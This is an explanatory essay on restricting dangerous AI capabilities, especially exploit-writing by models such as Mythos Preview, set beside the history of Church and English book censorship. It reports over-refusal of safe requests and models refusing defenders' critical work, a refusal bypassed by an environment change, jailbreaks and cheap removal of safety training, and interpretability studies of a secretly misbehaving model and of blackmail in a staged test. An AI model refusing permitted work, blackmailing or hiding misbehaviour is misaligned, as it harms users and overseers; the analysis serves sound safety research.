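# Restricting some capabilities of an AI model when its developers do not fully understand it

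## What is being restricted, and where can a restriction be applied?

Selective restriction means withholding some of the capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or withholding them from some users, while the rest stay available. The models concerned are mostly large language models, programs that take in and produce text, computer code or images. People use the same model to translate letters, write software and revise for a chemistry exam, but a few of its capabilities would also help someone break into a hospital's computers. Developers want to sell the model for uses like translation and study without helping anyone carry out such an attack.

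In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave the model to around 50 selected companies and organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). Everyone else went without its harmless abilities too. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's dangerous capabilities from being used. The plan depends on someone being able to identify the most dangerous capabilities and separate them from the rest.

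### Abilities that nobody wrote

Most software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but developers train large AI models without writing rules for skills such as French grammar or spotting bugs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Developers start with a network of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. Over weeks or months of training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The developers then refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers.

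Developers find out what a model can do after they have made it, and they are sometimes surprised. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. For example, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its skill at them grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is perhaps not so strange, since someone who reads code closely and reasons about it patiently already has much of the skill needed to find security flaws.

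A capability is a kind of task that a model can perform when asked and equipped well, whether or not it normally does so. For example, in controlled tests, the British government's AI Security Institute observed Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks after testers explicitly directed it to and gave it network access. The model has this capability even though a user who wants help with a spreadsheet will never see it.

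The equipment around a model can make a large difference to what it can do. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* reports that when the internet company Cloudflare pointed a capable model at a body of code and asked for vulnerabilities, the model covered very little of the code. Cloudflare succeeded with an eight-stage arrangement in which about fifty copies each looked for one class of attack, while a separate AI agent tried to disprove every finding. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep says that this sort of equipment changed his firm's test results more than swapping one model for another did.

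### One flaw, two kinds of user

Finding a flaw in software is the same work for a defender and an attacker, at least for most of the way. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, a set of 430 test tasks for AI models, split the work into three steps. They illustrate it with an old and public flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers:

- Security analysis explains the flaw. One PHP function handles errors badly, so the program can write data outside the memory set aside for it.
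- A proof of concept demonstrates the flaw. It is a small input that makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, and it gives nobody control of anything.
- An exploit uses the flaw. In this case it opens a remote command line on somebody's server.

A maintainer who has to repair PHP needs the analysis and will usually want the proof of concept too, to check that the repair worked. An intruder wants both to exploit the flaw. Such capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The user could be a criminal or a member of the network's own security staff, and the model's developer often lacks the context to tell which.

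Saebo and colleagues tried to draw a line between safe and risky somewhere along the three steps. They had three security experts, who were given detailed instructions and no time pressure, grade each proof of concept from 1 (it only shows that the flaw is reachable) to 4 (it already does the damage, or nearly), and they treated grades 3 and 4 as risky. To check the grades, they gave two AI models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With grade 4 material, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's from 21 to 26. The grades therefore reflect a real difference, but when the researchers compared the experts' ratings in pairs, more than one pair in six fell on opposite sides of the line.

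Whether a model should write exploits depends a good deal on who is asking, even though this looks like an easier case. Saebo and colleagues hold that every safety-aligned model should refuse to write one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), likewise say that what worried them most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and join them into a complete one. But defenders also want some of this ability, because a finding that comes with working code is much harder to dismiss than a vague warning. In November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for defenders it trusts, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws.

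### Knowledge, capability and act

People who talk about restricting a dangerous model may mean restricting its knowledge, its capabilities, or its acts. In the PHP case, the knowledge is the fact that a certain function handles errors badly, which anyone can look up. The capability is the ability to find flaws in a program that nobody has examined. The act is breaking into a particular server on a particular day.

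Some developers try to restrict what a model knows. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly published model, treats dual-use and military knowledge as generally harmful in any model for the public. The developers tested the model before release, then tested versions with the refusals removed, and got no useful dual-use information in the cases they analysed. Restricting knowledge is sensible where the danger consists of facts. It would do little to stop a model from finding software flaws, because the model could find a new flaw without knowing any of the published ones.

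The law mostly deals with acts. Anderljung and Hazell point out that unauthorised access to a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison in the United States, and that the police generally punish crimes instead of removing the means to commit them. A developer can also try to restrict what a model does without weakening its capabilities. For example, OpenAI says it trains GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. Restricting acts requires knowing the circumstances, such as who owns a server and whether the owner agreed to the access.

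A restriction on what a model does can leave the underlying capability in place, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks it. R&D World reports that when Cloudflare's staff asked Mythos Preview directly for a proof of concept against live infrastructure, it refused and offered a defensive audit. It already had the capability, because it complied when they asked again after an unrelated change to the environment.

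### Where a restriction can go

A developer or government can restrict a model at six main points, from its training data to the decision to publish the model. In the table, "operator" means whoever applies the restriction.

| Point of restriction | What the operator does | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes dangerous material before training | Which material gives rise to the capability |
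| Parameters | Trains the finished model further to take the capability out | How to tell that it has gone, and what else depended on it |
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline certain requests | What harmful requests look like, disguised ones included |
| Filters | Has a second system block requests or answers | What a dangerous text looks like, often without its context |
| Choice of users | Gives the capability to vetted people only | Who they are and what they want it for |
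| Release of the whole model | Keeps it private, runs it as a service or publishes the parameters | The worst that others could do with it, including after altering it |

**Training data.** Data filtering works best when the unwanted material is easy to recognise. For example, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. The data that teaches a model to find software flaws is harder to isolate. An operator could delete every text on computer security and keep the ordinary code, but if the account of Mythos Preview's training is right, the model might still gain the skill from its general ability in coding and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of the data relate to the capabilities that emerge, and that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on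 narrow behaviours. Removing enough data to prevent flaw-finding would presumably also remove much of the model's programming skill.

**Parameters.** The operator can instead train the finished model to lose a capability, which researchers call unlearning. Bengio and colleagues warn that current methods can be fragile and can damage other abilities. It is also unclear whether a model has separate skills for finding bugs to fix and finding bugs to exploit, so unlearning may not be able to remove one without the other.

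**Trained refusals.** The developer leaves the capability in place and trains the model on examples of requests and proper responses until it declines the bad requests. This takes good examples, but the developer doesn't need to know how the model finds flaws. The model must then extend the examples to requests nobody thought of. Saebo and colleagues tested seven models that run only on their developers' computers. Five of them refused every risky request but also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. Determined users also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. One jailbreak is to split a harmful job into innocent-looking questions and ask each in a separate conversation.

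**Filters.** A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Its operator doesn't need to understand the main model, but must decide what the classifier should look for. The classifier may also see only a few lines of text. In 2023, DALL-E 2 refused an apparently harmless request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by their behaviour over many requests, because repeated suspicious requests are more informative than one odd question.

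**Choice of users.** Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that are closed to the public. The developer then relies on understanding those users instead of understanding the model. A developer can offer one model in two versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic needed to know that Mythos Preview found flaws and who would receive the model, but it didn't need to know how the model found them.

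The early evidence on that choice is fairly encouraging. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large US technology firms in the scheme with Chinese and Russian firms outside it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The comparison holds only if the American firms had no other reason to search harder in those months. Mosk also notes a drawback, which is that the restricted release made software security uneven between firms in different countries.

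Restricting the wrong users also causes problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face's defenders asked leading models to help with the response, but the models refused some of the critical work. According to Saebo and colleagues, the defenders switched to open-weight models, which they could run themselves.

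**Release of the whole model.** An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Short of that, a developer can keep a model entirely private, offer it through an application, let customers' programs send it requests, or let customers train it further on the developer's machines. Publishing the parameters differs from these options because nobody can recall the copies. Filters and refusals are also often easy to remove from a downloaded model. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, notes that a user could often disable the filters by changing a few lines of code, and that one study undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

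Someone who publishes a model therefore has to know its capabilities more completely than someone who runs it as a service and can correct mistakes later. Keeping the model private requires the least knowledge, because knowing of one sufficiently alarming capability is enough to justify it. It is also the only option on the list that is certain to prevent every harmless use as well.

### Reading a book and reading a model

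A model's developer can print every one of its parameters, but nobody can tell from those numbers everything the model can do. A censor who wants to ban a book's page, by contrast, can read the whole book first, although the censor may still misjudge the page and readers may find another copy.

Developers instead ask the model to perform tasks and watch what it does. If it breaks into a test network, they learn that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the capability or the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. Anderljung and Hazell concluded in 2023 that such assessments would not be fully comprehensive, because the uses of a model are hard to foresee. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders added software around certain models and brought out greater cyber capabilities than testing before release had measured. These limits of testing affect all six points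 of restriction, including those that seem to need no insight into the model, because an operator who runs filters or vets users still needs some idea of what to filter or vet for.

People can disagree even about a closely watched capability, as they did about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a striking leap in scores on many benchmarks, and the company thought the model too dangerous for general release. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reported that the model had found one confirmed flaw, of low severity, in 178,000 lines of his code, and he called the rollout a marketing stunt. Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI was still collecting the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recorded the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a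 range of cyber benchmarks. However, R&D World reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated takeover of a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. Stenberg's result and the Institute's are compatible, because earlier AI tools had already found more flaws in curl than Mythos Preview did, so there may have been few left to find, whereas the simulated network was full of known weaknesses.

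## What do developers understand about their models, and what do they not?

Anthropic claims that the hacking skill of Mythos Preview grew out of more general training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model for it. This describes only what the developers were aiming for and leaves open how much writing about security the training data contained.

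Developers may not know what a model can do, how it does it, or what will happen when people use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff knew that the model could write working attacks on web browsers. They could not fully explain the calculations it used to do so, and they were unsure whether attackers or defenders would benefit first. These three gaps in knowledge weaken a restriction to very different degrees, though people often lump them together by saying that nobody understands AI.

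### Forecasting a skill before the model exists

The ability to exploit software flaws rose abruptly from one Anthropic model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. The AI Security Institute also found an improvement in its own tests, and noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

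Developers can forecast a larger model's average error fairly well. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters. A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of a much more expensive model before paying to train it.

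But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could get much better at writing exploits without changing that average much. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how well loss predicts particular skills. In predictable cases, a task score *y* follows the formula *y* = *a*·exp(*cx*) + *b*, where *x* measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to results from small models. Only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study followed this formula. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

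Small choices in method also changed the results. On one question-answering test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured *x* on web text or computer code. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed other people's experiments and rescored only models with at most a billion parameters, so the 39 percent is not a success rate for today's largest models. They also acknowledge that better methods may be developed.

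By then, researchers had argued for years about the sudden jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said this means nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences.

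In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to do a sum with a five-digit answer, and only a fully correct answer counts. If it gets each digit right half the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will score about 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The score can therefore seem to jump even when accuracy per digit improves steadily. Schaeffer and his co-authors redrew the published jumps with smoother measures and found mostly smooth curves, although they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

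Du and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On two multiple-choice exams, they replaced the right-or-wrong marks with the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The jump remained, and it came when the model's loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports sudden changes on several smooth measures at once, though in small models. So marking probably explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats the question as contested.

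Whether capabilities appear suddenly or improve gradually matters less than one might expect when deciding what to restrict. An exploit either gives an attacker access to a server or doesn't, so a hospital should care about the all-or-nothing score. A score that shows gradual improvement helps only a developer who was already measuring it.

Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of such a curve. Carlini and colleagues regularly run models against about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little more than twice as many. At grade 5, Opus 4.6 produced none and Mythos Preview produced ten. This compares only one pair of models, but it suggests looking for trends on easier versions of a task.

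van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. The trouble with a hard test is that all the small models score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. The researchers therefore give the models help. They may show the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that fail without any. In its simplest form, their law is

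accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where *C* is the size of the model or of its training run (on a logarithmic scale), *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. They estimate the three β's from small models with many levels of help, then set *H* to zero and put in the *C* of the large model.

In one case, researchers used training runs with at most a thousandth of the target model's computing power to forecast its score on school mathematics. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while an ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across all the models and tests they examined, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. However, the method needs careful data. When the researchers used only one training run at each size, instead of averaging over several, the mean error in the school mathematics experiment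 rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

This is progress on predicting a skill that somebody has already identified. The forecaster needs a set of problems with verified solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues tried only mathematics and exam questions, not safety tests. They suggest that a hint for a longer task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. A developer might forecast exploit-writing this way, because there are plenty of existing exploits to make hints from. The method can't forecast a danger that nobody has written a test for, because it would have no solutions to use as hints.

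### What researchers can read inside a model

Developers can try to explain a trained model's behaviour by studying the calculations that produce it, which is called interpretability research. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but each time the model processes a text, each of its layers produces new numbers called activations. Much of the research tries to translate these activations into terms people can understand.

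By late 2026 researchers had several tools for studying what happens inside a model. A probe checks the model's activations for one concept chosen beforehand. Dictionary methods split the activations into recurring patterns without a starting list of concepts, but someone must then work out what each pattern means. Attribution graphs trace which patterns led to a particular answer. Other methods describe the activations in ordinary sentences, but they take more resources and the descriptions may be made up.

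In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) added a tool that needs less computation, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at a given layer would change the words that the model is likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. For layer *l*, it is the average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h_l* over a thousand prompts, where *h* stands for the activations. The lens turns the activations at any point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it produces them.

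Developers can sometimes find concepts in a model's activations that don't appear in its output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the activations, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern helped produce the answer. They also examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave when writing code. On ordinary coding requests its output looked harmless, but the words "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its activations.

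The lens can also help people judge whether a model's good behaviour in a test is genuine. In a staged scenario that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail at first, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns behind those words.

These findings are evidence that something is present, but nobody can yet use such evidence to certify that a skill is absent. For example, the misbehaving coding model's telltale words appeared only on coding requests. On other requests, the lens detected nothing in any version of the model, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the fault being confined to coding. An inspector who happened to choose only those other requests would have wrongly concluded that the model had no fault.

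Anthropic also estimates that the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then misidentified the language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills therefore seem able to run without the patterns the lens can read. Some bug-finding evidently does use these patterns, since the word "ERROR" appears in the lens when Claude reads faulty code, but Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which computations will use them.

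The basic lens has patterns only for single entries in the model's vocabulary, so an idea like "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. Some of the lists it produces make no sense to the researchers. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the three are connected. Writing an exploit takes a long chain of connected steps, so even a perfect list of concepts would not be a list of the model's skills.

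### Abilities added after training

Even a complete list of a model's abilities at the end of its initial training would soon go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after that point. Some of these change the model's parameters, as when a developer refines a model for a particular kind of task. Others leave the parameters unchanged and give the model more computing power when it answers, so that it can work through intermediate steps first.

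Tools add abilities in a fairly simple way. A model that can run programs can try an exploit, read the error message and try again, instead of having to guess whether the exploit works, as a model that only produces text must. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program it could run, in a setup similar to Cloudflare's but simpler. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then searched different files, and a final copy checked each reported bug. The setup requires no change to the model's parameters, and anyone with access to the model and some time could build one like it.

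Spending more on testing can reveal a model's capabilities, much as better tools can. The researchers ran this arrangement about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. If one run in a thousand succeeds, a tester who can afford only twenty will miss the flaw about 98 percent of the time, and may honestly report that the model cannot find it.

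Tools and repetition may only reveal abilities that a model already had. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes in its review of recent studies that some later training also often draws out latent abilities. Models with similar amounts of initial training therefore end up performing very differently, so a model's danger should not be judged by the size of its training run alone. Whether an ability was added or revealed makes little difference to the owner of the hospital network or to a restriction. A decision to release a model rests on what people could do with it at the time, and someone may build a better arrangement of tools and repetition a month later.

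### What happens when people use it

Even if interpretability succeeded completely, developers would still not know all the consequences of a model's capabilities, because many of these depend on things outside the model. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Whether those discoveries make the world safer depends on how quickly the maintainers, many of them volunteers, deal with the rest, which no one could determine by examining the model's parameters.

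Carlini and colleagues expect models like theirs to favour defenders in the long run, but think that attackers could gain first if AI companies are careless about release. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and to some extent they did, but defenders now rely on them. The precedent is encouraging, but it is only one case, and an ordinary fuzzer only finds crashes, whereas Mythos Preview also wrote exploits overnight for some Anthropic engineers with no security training.

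Bengio and colleagues say that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. They add that governments may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities for AI safety, reports that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). This figure counts discoveries rather than break-ins, and the increase could be good or bad depending on who found the flaws.

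### The comparison with medicines

A sceptic might say that it is not unusual to use something without fully understanding it. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. Regulators license medicines on the evidence of trials, without requiring the manufacturer to explain how they work. If trials are enough for medicines, it is not obvious why an AI model should need more.

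I think the sceptic is right about mechanism, but a drug trial depends on conditions that a general model doesn't meet. Researchers give a fixed compound at a set dose to people with a named condition and compare them with similar people who did not get it. The result applies to later patients because they take the same drug and are similar enough to the people in the trial. A general model has no fixed list of uses, and what it can do changes with the tools available to it. Some of its users also work hard to get something harmful out of it, while patients rarely try to do this with their medicine.

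Doctors prescribe drugs for conditions that the licence doesn't mention, and regulators sometimes withdraw a drug when a rare side effect turns up years later. A developer that runs a model as a service can also watch for problems and withdraw it. But a doctor who prescribes a drug outside its licence still has a particular patient and purpose in mind, while the developer of a general model may have no idea what the next request will be.

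The comparison works best for narrow questions. Researchers can measure a model's uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. They can give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well both do the same task. The Singapore Consensus calls for more such studies, and for gradual real-world trials, similar to clinical trials, of how models affect mental health. Both kinds of study measure an outcome that researchers have thought of in advance, so a good result would not show that the model has no other dangerous abilities.

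A developer could make a model more like a medicine by permitting only a list of approved uses. An assistant that only answers questions about train tickets would be much easier to test, but it would lose most of what makes a general model worth paying for.

### Which gaps weaken a restriction

Not knowing what a model can do is the most damaging of the three, because developers cannot specifically restrict an ability they have not noticed.

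Not knowing how a model works matters much less when a developer restricts it by choosing its users, as in Project Glasswing, than when the developer tries to remove a skill from its parameters. Tests can only sample what a model does, so a good explanation of how it works may be the only way to show that a skill is missing. Until researchers have one, developers will also remain partly ignorant of what their models can do.

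Uncertainty about consequences mainly affects how strict the restrictions should be and how quickly to relax them. A developer who can't tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more can start with a few users and add others later, which is easier than taking access back. Carlini and colleagues give roughly this reason for Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Defenders may not have long, since open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues.

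## How did censors and secrecy officials sort dangerous knowledge?

Developers who offer a powerful model to a few approved users first are following an old practice. Italian doctors in the sixteenth century often owned books that the Catholic Church had banned. When the physician Girolamo Mercuriale moved from Bologna to a post in Pisa in 1595, he needed a licence to bring his library. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020), a history of medical censorship in Italy, describes how the Church banned some useful books, cut passages out of others, and licensed professionals to read books that stayed forbidden to everyone else.

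Censors and secrecy officials could at least read what they were restricting, though this helped them less than one might expect.

### From banned authors to corrected books

After the Reformation, Catholic authorities published lists of books that Catholics must not read, first in Paris in 1544 and later in Rome in 1559. They banned the religious works of Luther and Calvin, but also books by Protestants that did not discuss religion. An inspector needed very little understanding to apply this rule, because he only had to read the author's name on the title page.

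The rule worked badly for medicine, because an author's religion was a poor guide to whether a medical book was dangerous. Protestants such as Leonhart Fuchs and Conrad Gessner had written the best reference books on medicinal plants, and other Protestants had edited the best texts of the ancient Greek physicians. Catholic doctors complained that the ban interfered with their work. *Forbidden knowledge*, Martin's (2021) review of Marcus's book, reports that the Church saw relatively little in medical writings as heretical in itself.

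Censors therefore needed a class of books between the banned and the free. According to the University of Notre Dame's account of the Spanish lists, the scholar Benito Arias Montano was given the task of compiling a new kind of Index, for books that people could keep once the offending passages had been removed. The Church called this expurgation, or correction. Owners and inquisitors did it with ink, knives, and paper glued over the text. In one medical bibliography, a censor following Spanish instructions of 1612 kept the entry on Fuchs but crossed out the word "useful".

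Only an expert could decide which passages to remove, so between 1596 and 1607 the Church asked scholars throughout Italy to help. At Padua, then the leading medical university in Europe, the attempt largely failed. Owners refused to hand over their books, and few professors finished the tedious job of listing passages. Marcus finds that the professors evaded and undermined the order. The people who understood the books best also wanted to keep using them. Girolamo Rossi, a physician in Ravenna, was more eager to help. He sent Rome corrections for more than a dozen books and struck references to heretics from his own writings.

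The historian Madeline McMahon has her students correct an early modern text as censors did, playing lawyers, theologians, Jesuit mathematicians or hard-up booksellers. They find that they have to follow the argument closely to do it, and that their role strongly affects what they cut.

The Church licensed approved readers to read banned books, and reading them became an ordinary part of professional life. Marcus examined nearly six thousand requests for these licences. About a tenth were requests from physicians that the authorities granted.

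### The corrections to Copernicus

Historians can trace the correction of one book, Nicolaus Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* (1543), from the original decision to the surviving copies. In it, Copernicus argued that the earth spins daily and travels around the sun, and he gave astronomers a way to calculate the planets' positions on that basis. The Church reacted very little for seventy years, but by 1616 Galileo was arguing that the earth really moved and that people should interpret Scripture accordingly. On 24 February that year, a committee of consultants to the Roman Inquisition called the sun-centred system "foolish and absurd in philosophy" (Vatican Observatory, 2016).

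Ten days later the Church's committee for censoring books published its *1616 Decree of the Holy Congregation for the Index against Copernicanism*. The committee completely banned a printed letter by the friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini, who had argued that a moving earth agreed with the Bible. It only suspended Copernicus's book "until corrected".

*The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (Gingerich, 1981) summarises a report, probably by Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani, that explains the milder treatment. The Church needed astronomy for its calendar, so it had to preserve the book. Removing the earth's motion would destroy Copernicus's system instead of correcting it. The report therefore proposed rewording the passages that treated the earth's motion as a fact to make them hypothetical.

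Caetani saw that the calculations depended on the moving earth, so nobody could remove the earth's motion and keep the calculations. He left the method intact and changed only how Copernicus seemed to regard it. But a reader of the corrected book could still learn everything needed to work out the forbidden doctrine and believe it.

The censors issued a short list of corrections in 1620, which the Vatican Observatory reprints in full in English. They changed a chapter on the demonstration of the earth's triple motion to one on the *hypothesis* of its triple motion. They deleted a sentence about the size of the Almighty's handiwork, apparently to avoid implying that God endorsed the system. They struck the words "these three stars" from a heading because the earth is not a star. They considered removing a chapter that rebutted the old arguments for a stationary earth, but chose to amend it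 so that the book would still read in order.

Gingerich says that the committee announced such precise instructions for no other book. The pope's theologian had published a volume of corrections to other works in 1607, but Marcus says he did so on his own after the official effort had stalled. Most owners of a suspended book had to wait for corrections or guess what they would be.

Because the corrections were so precise, historians can also check who obeyed. Gingerich spent three decades tracking down copies of the two sixteenth-century editions and found 601, about half of all those printed, according to the London Review of Books' *The Book Nobody Read*. In his count of 1981, 33 of about 400 copies in Europe contained the corrections. He estimated that owners or censors had corrected about 60 percent of the copies then in Italy. He found no corrected copies in Spain and Portugal and very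 few in France, although Jesuit libraries there held many copies. SpaceNews reported that the finished census showed the same pattern. Exceptions include a copy from a Jesuit college, now in Poznań, that PCPS-CE describes as bearing every correction. Lost copies may have been different, but among the surviving ones the gap between Italy and everywhere else is very large.

Even people who obeyed censored their copies in different ways. Some covered the text completely, while Galileo struck out passages so lightly that they stayed legible. In Madrid, the theologian Juan de Pineda, who edited the Spanish Index, owned the 1566 edition, which also contained a treatise on Copernicus's doctrine by his Lutheran pupil Rheticus, a banned author. Pineda cut out the treatise but left Copernicus's own text intact.

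In May 1616, about two months after the decree, Paolo Sarpi, a legal adviser to the Venetian government, warned that it would puzzle people to suspend "an old book seen by the whole world", as quoted by the Vatican Observatory. Gingerich judges that the correction failed and mostly gave Copernicus publicity. He thinks Galileo's later trial did far more damage, destroying creative science in Italy for several generations, though that is a large effect to attribute to one trial.

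The rule also outlasted the reasons for it. The Church dropped its general ban on books teaching the earth's motion in 1758 but kept Copernicus on the Index by name, and the Biblioteca Casanatense's *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still* notes that many people remarked on the ambiguity. In 1819 the official who approved books in Rome rejected an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele because it treated the earth's motion as a fact. Casanovas remarks in *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616* that Settele would have had no difficulty if he had presented the motion as only a supposition. Settele appealed to the pope, who found no obstacle to the book in August 1820. Copernicus came off the Index in 1835.

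### Who is fit to license a book?

While the Church mostly corrected books that people already owned, English governments tried to stop dangerous books before anyone printed them. A 1637 decree required publishers to give a licenser two manuscript copies. If the licenser approved the book, he returned one copy and kept the other to ensure that nobody changed the text afterwards, according to Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*. Bishops' chaplains did much of the reading. The Company of Stationers, a guild of printers and booksellers, oversaw the trade, according to Dobranski in *Principle and Politics*.

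Parliament set up its own licensing system in June 1643, during the civil war. It admitted in the preamble to the *Order Of The Long Parliament For The Regulating Of Printing* that its earlier orders had "taken little or no effect". It tried to match licensers to subjects, with physicians for medical books and the astrologer John Booker for almanacs. Booker knew about almanacs, but he also competed with the people who wrote them. In 1644 he cut so much from an almanac by William Lilly that Lilly complained to members of Parliament, who let him reprint it as he liked.

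That November the poet John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet written as a speech to Parliament and published without a licence. Much of it defends the value of reading bad books alongside good ones, but Milton also argues that licensing would attract the wrong people. He thought a fair judge of books had to be unusually learned and careful, and that such a person would hate spending his days reading manuscripts he had not chosen and would soon quit. He expected the job to fall to people who were ignorant and negligent, or who wanted the money.

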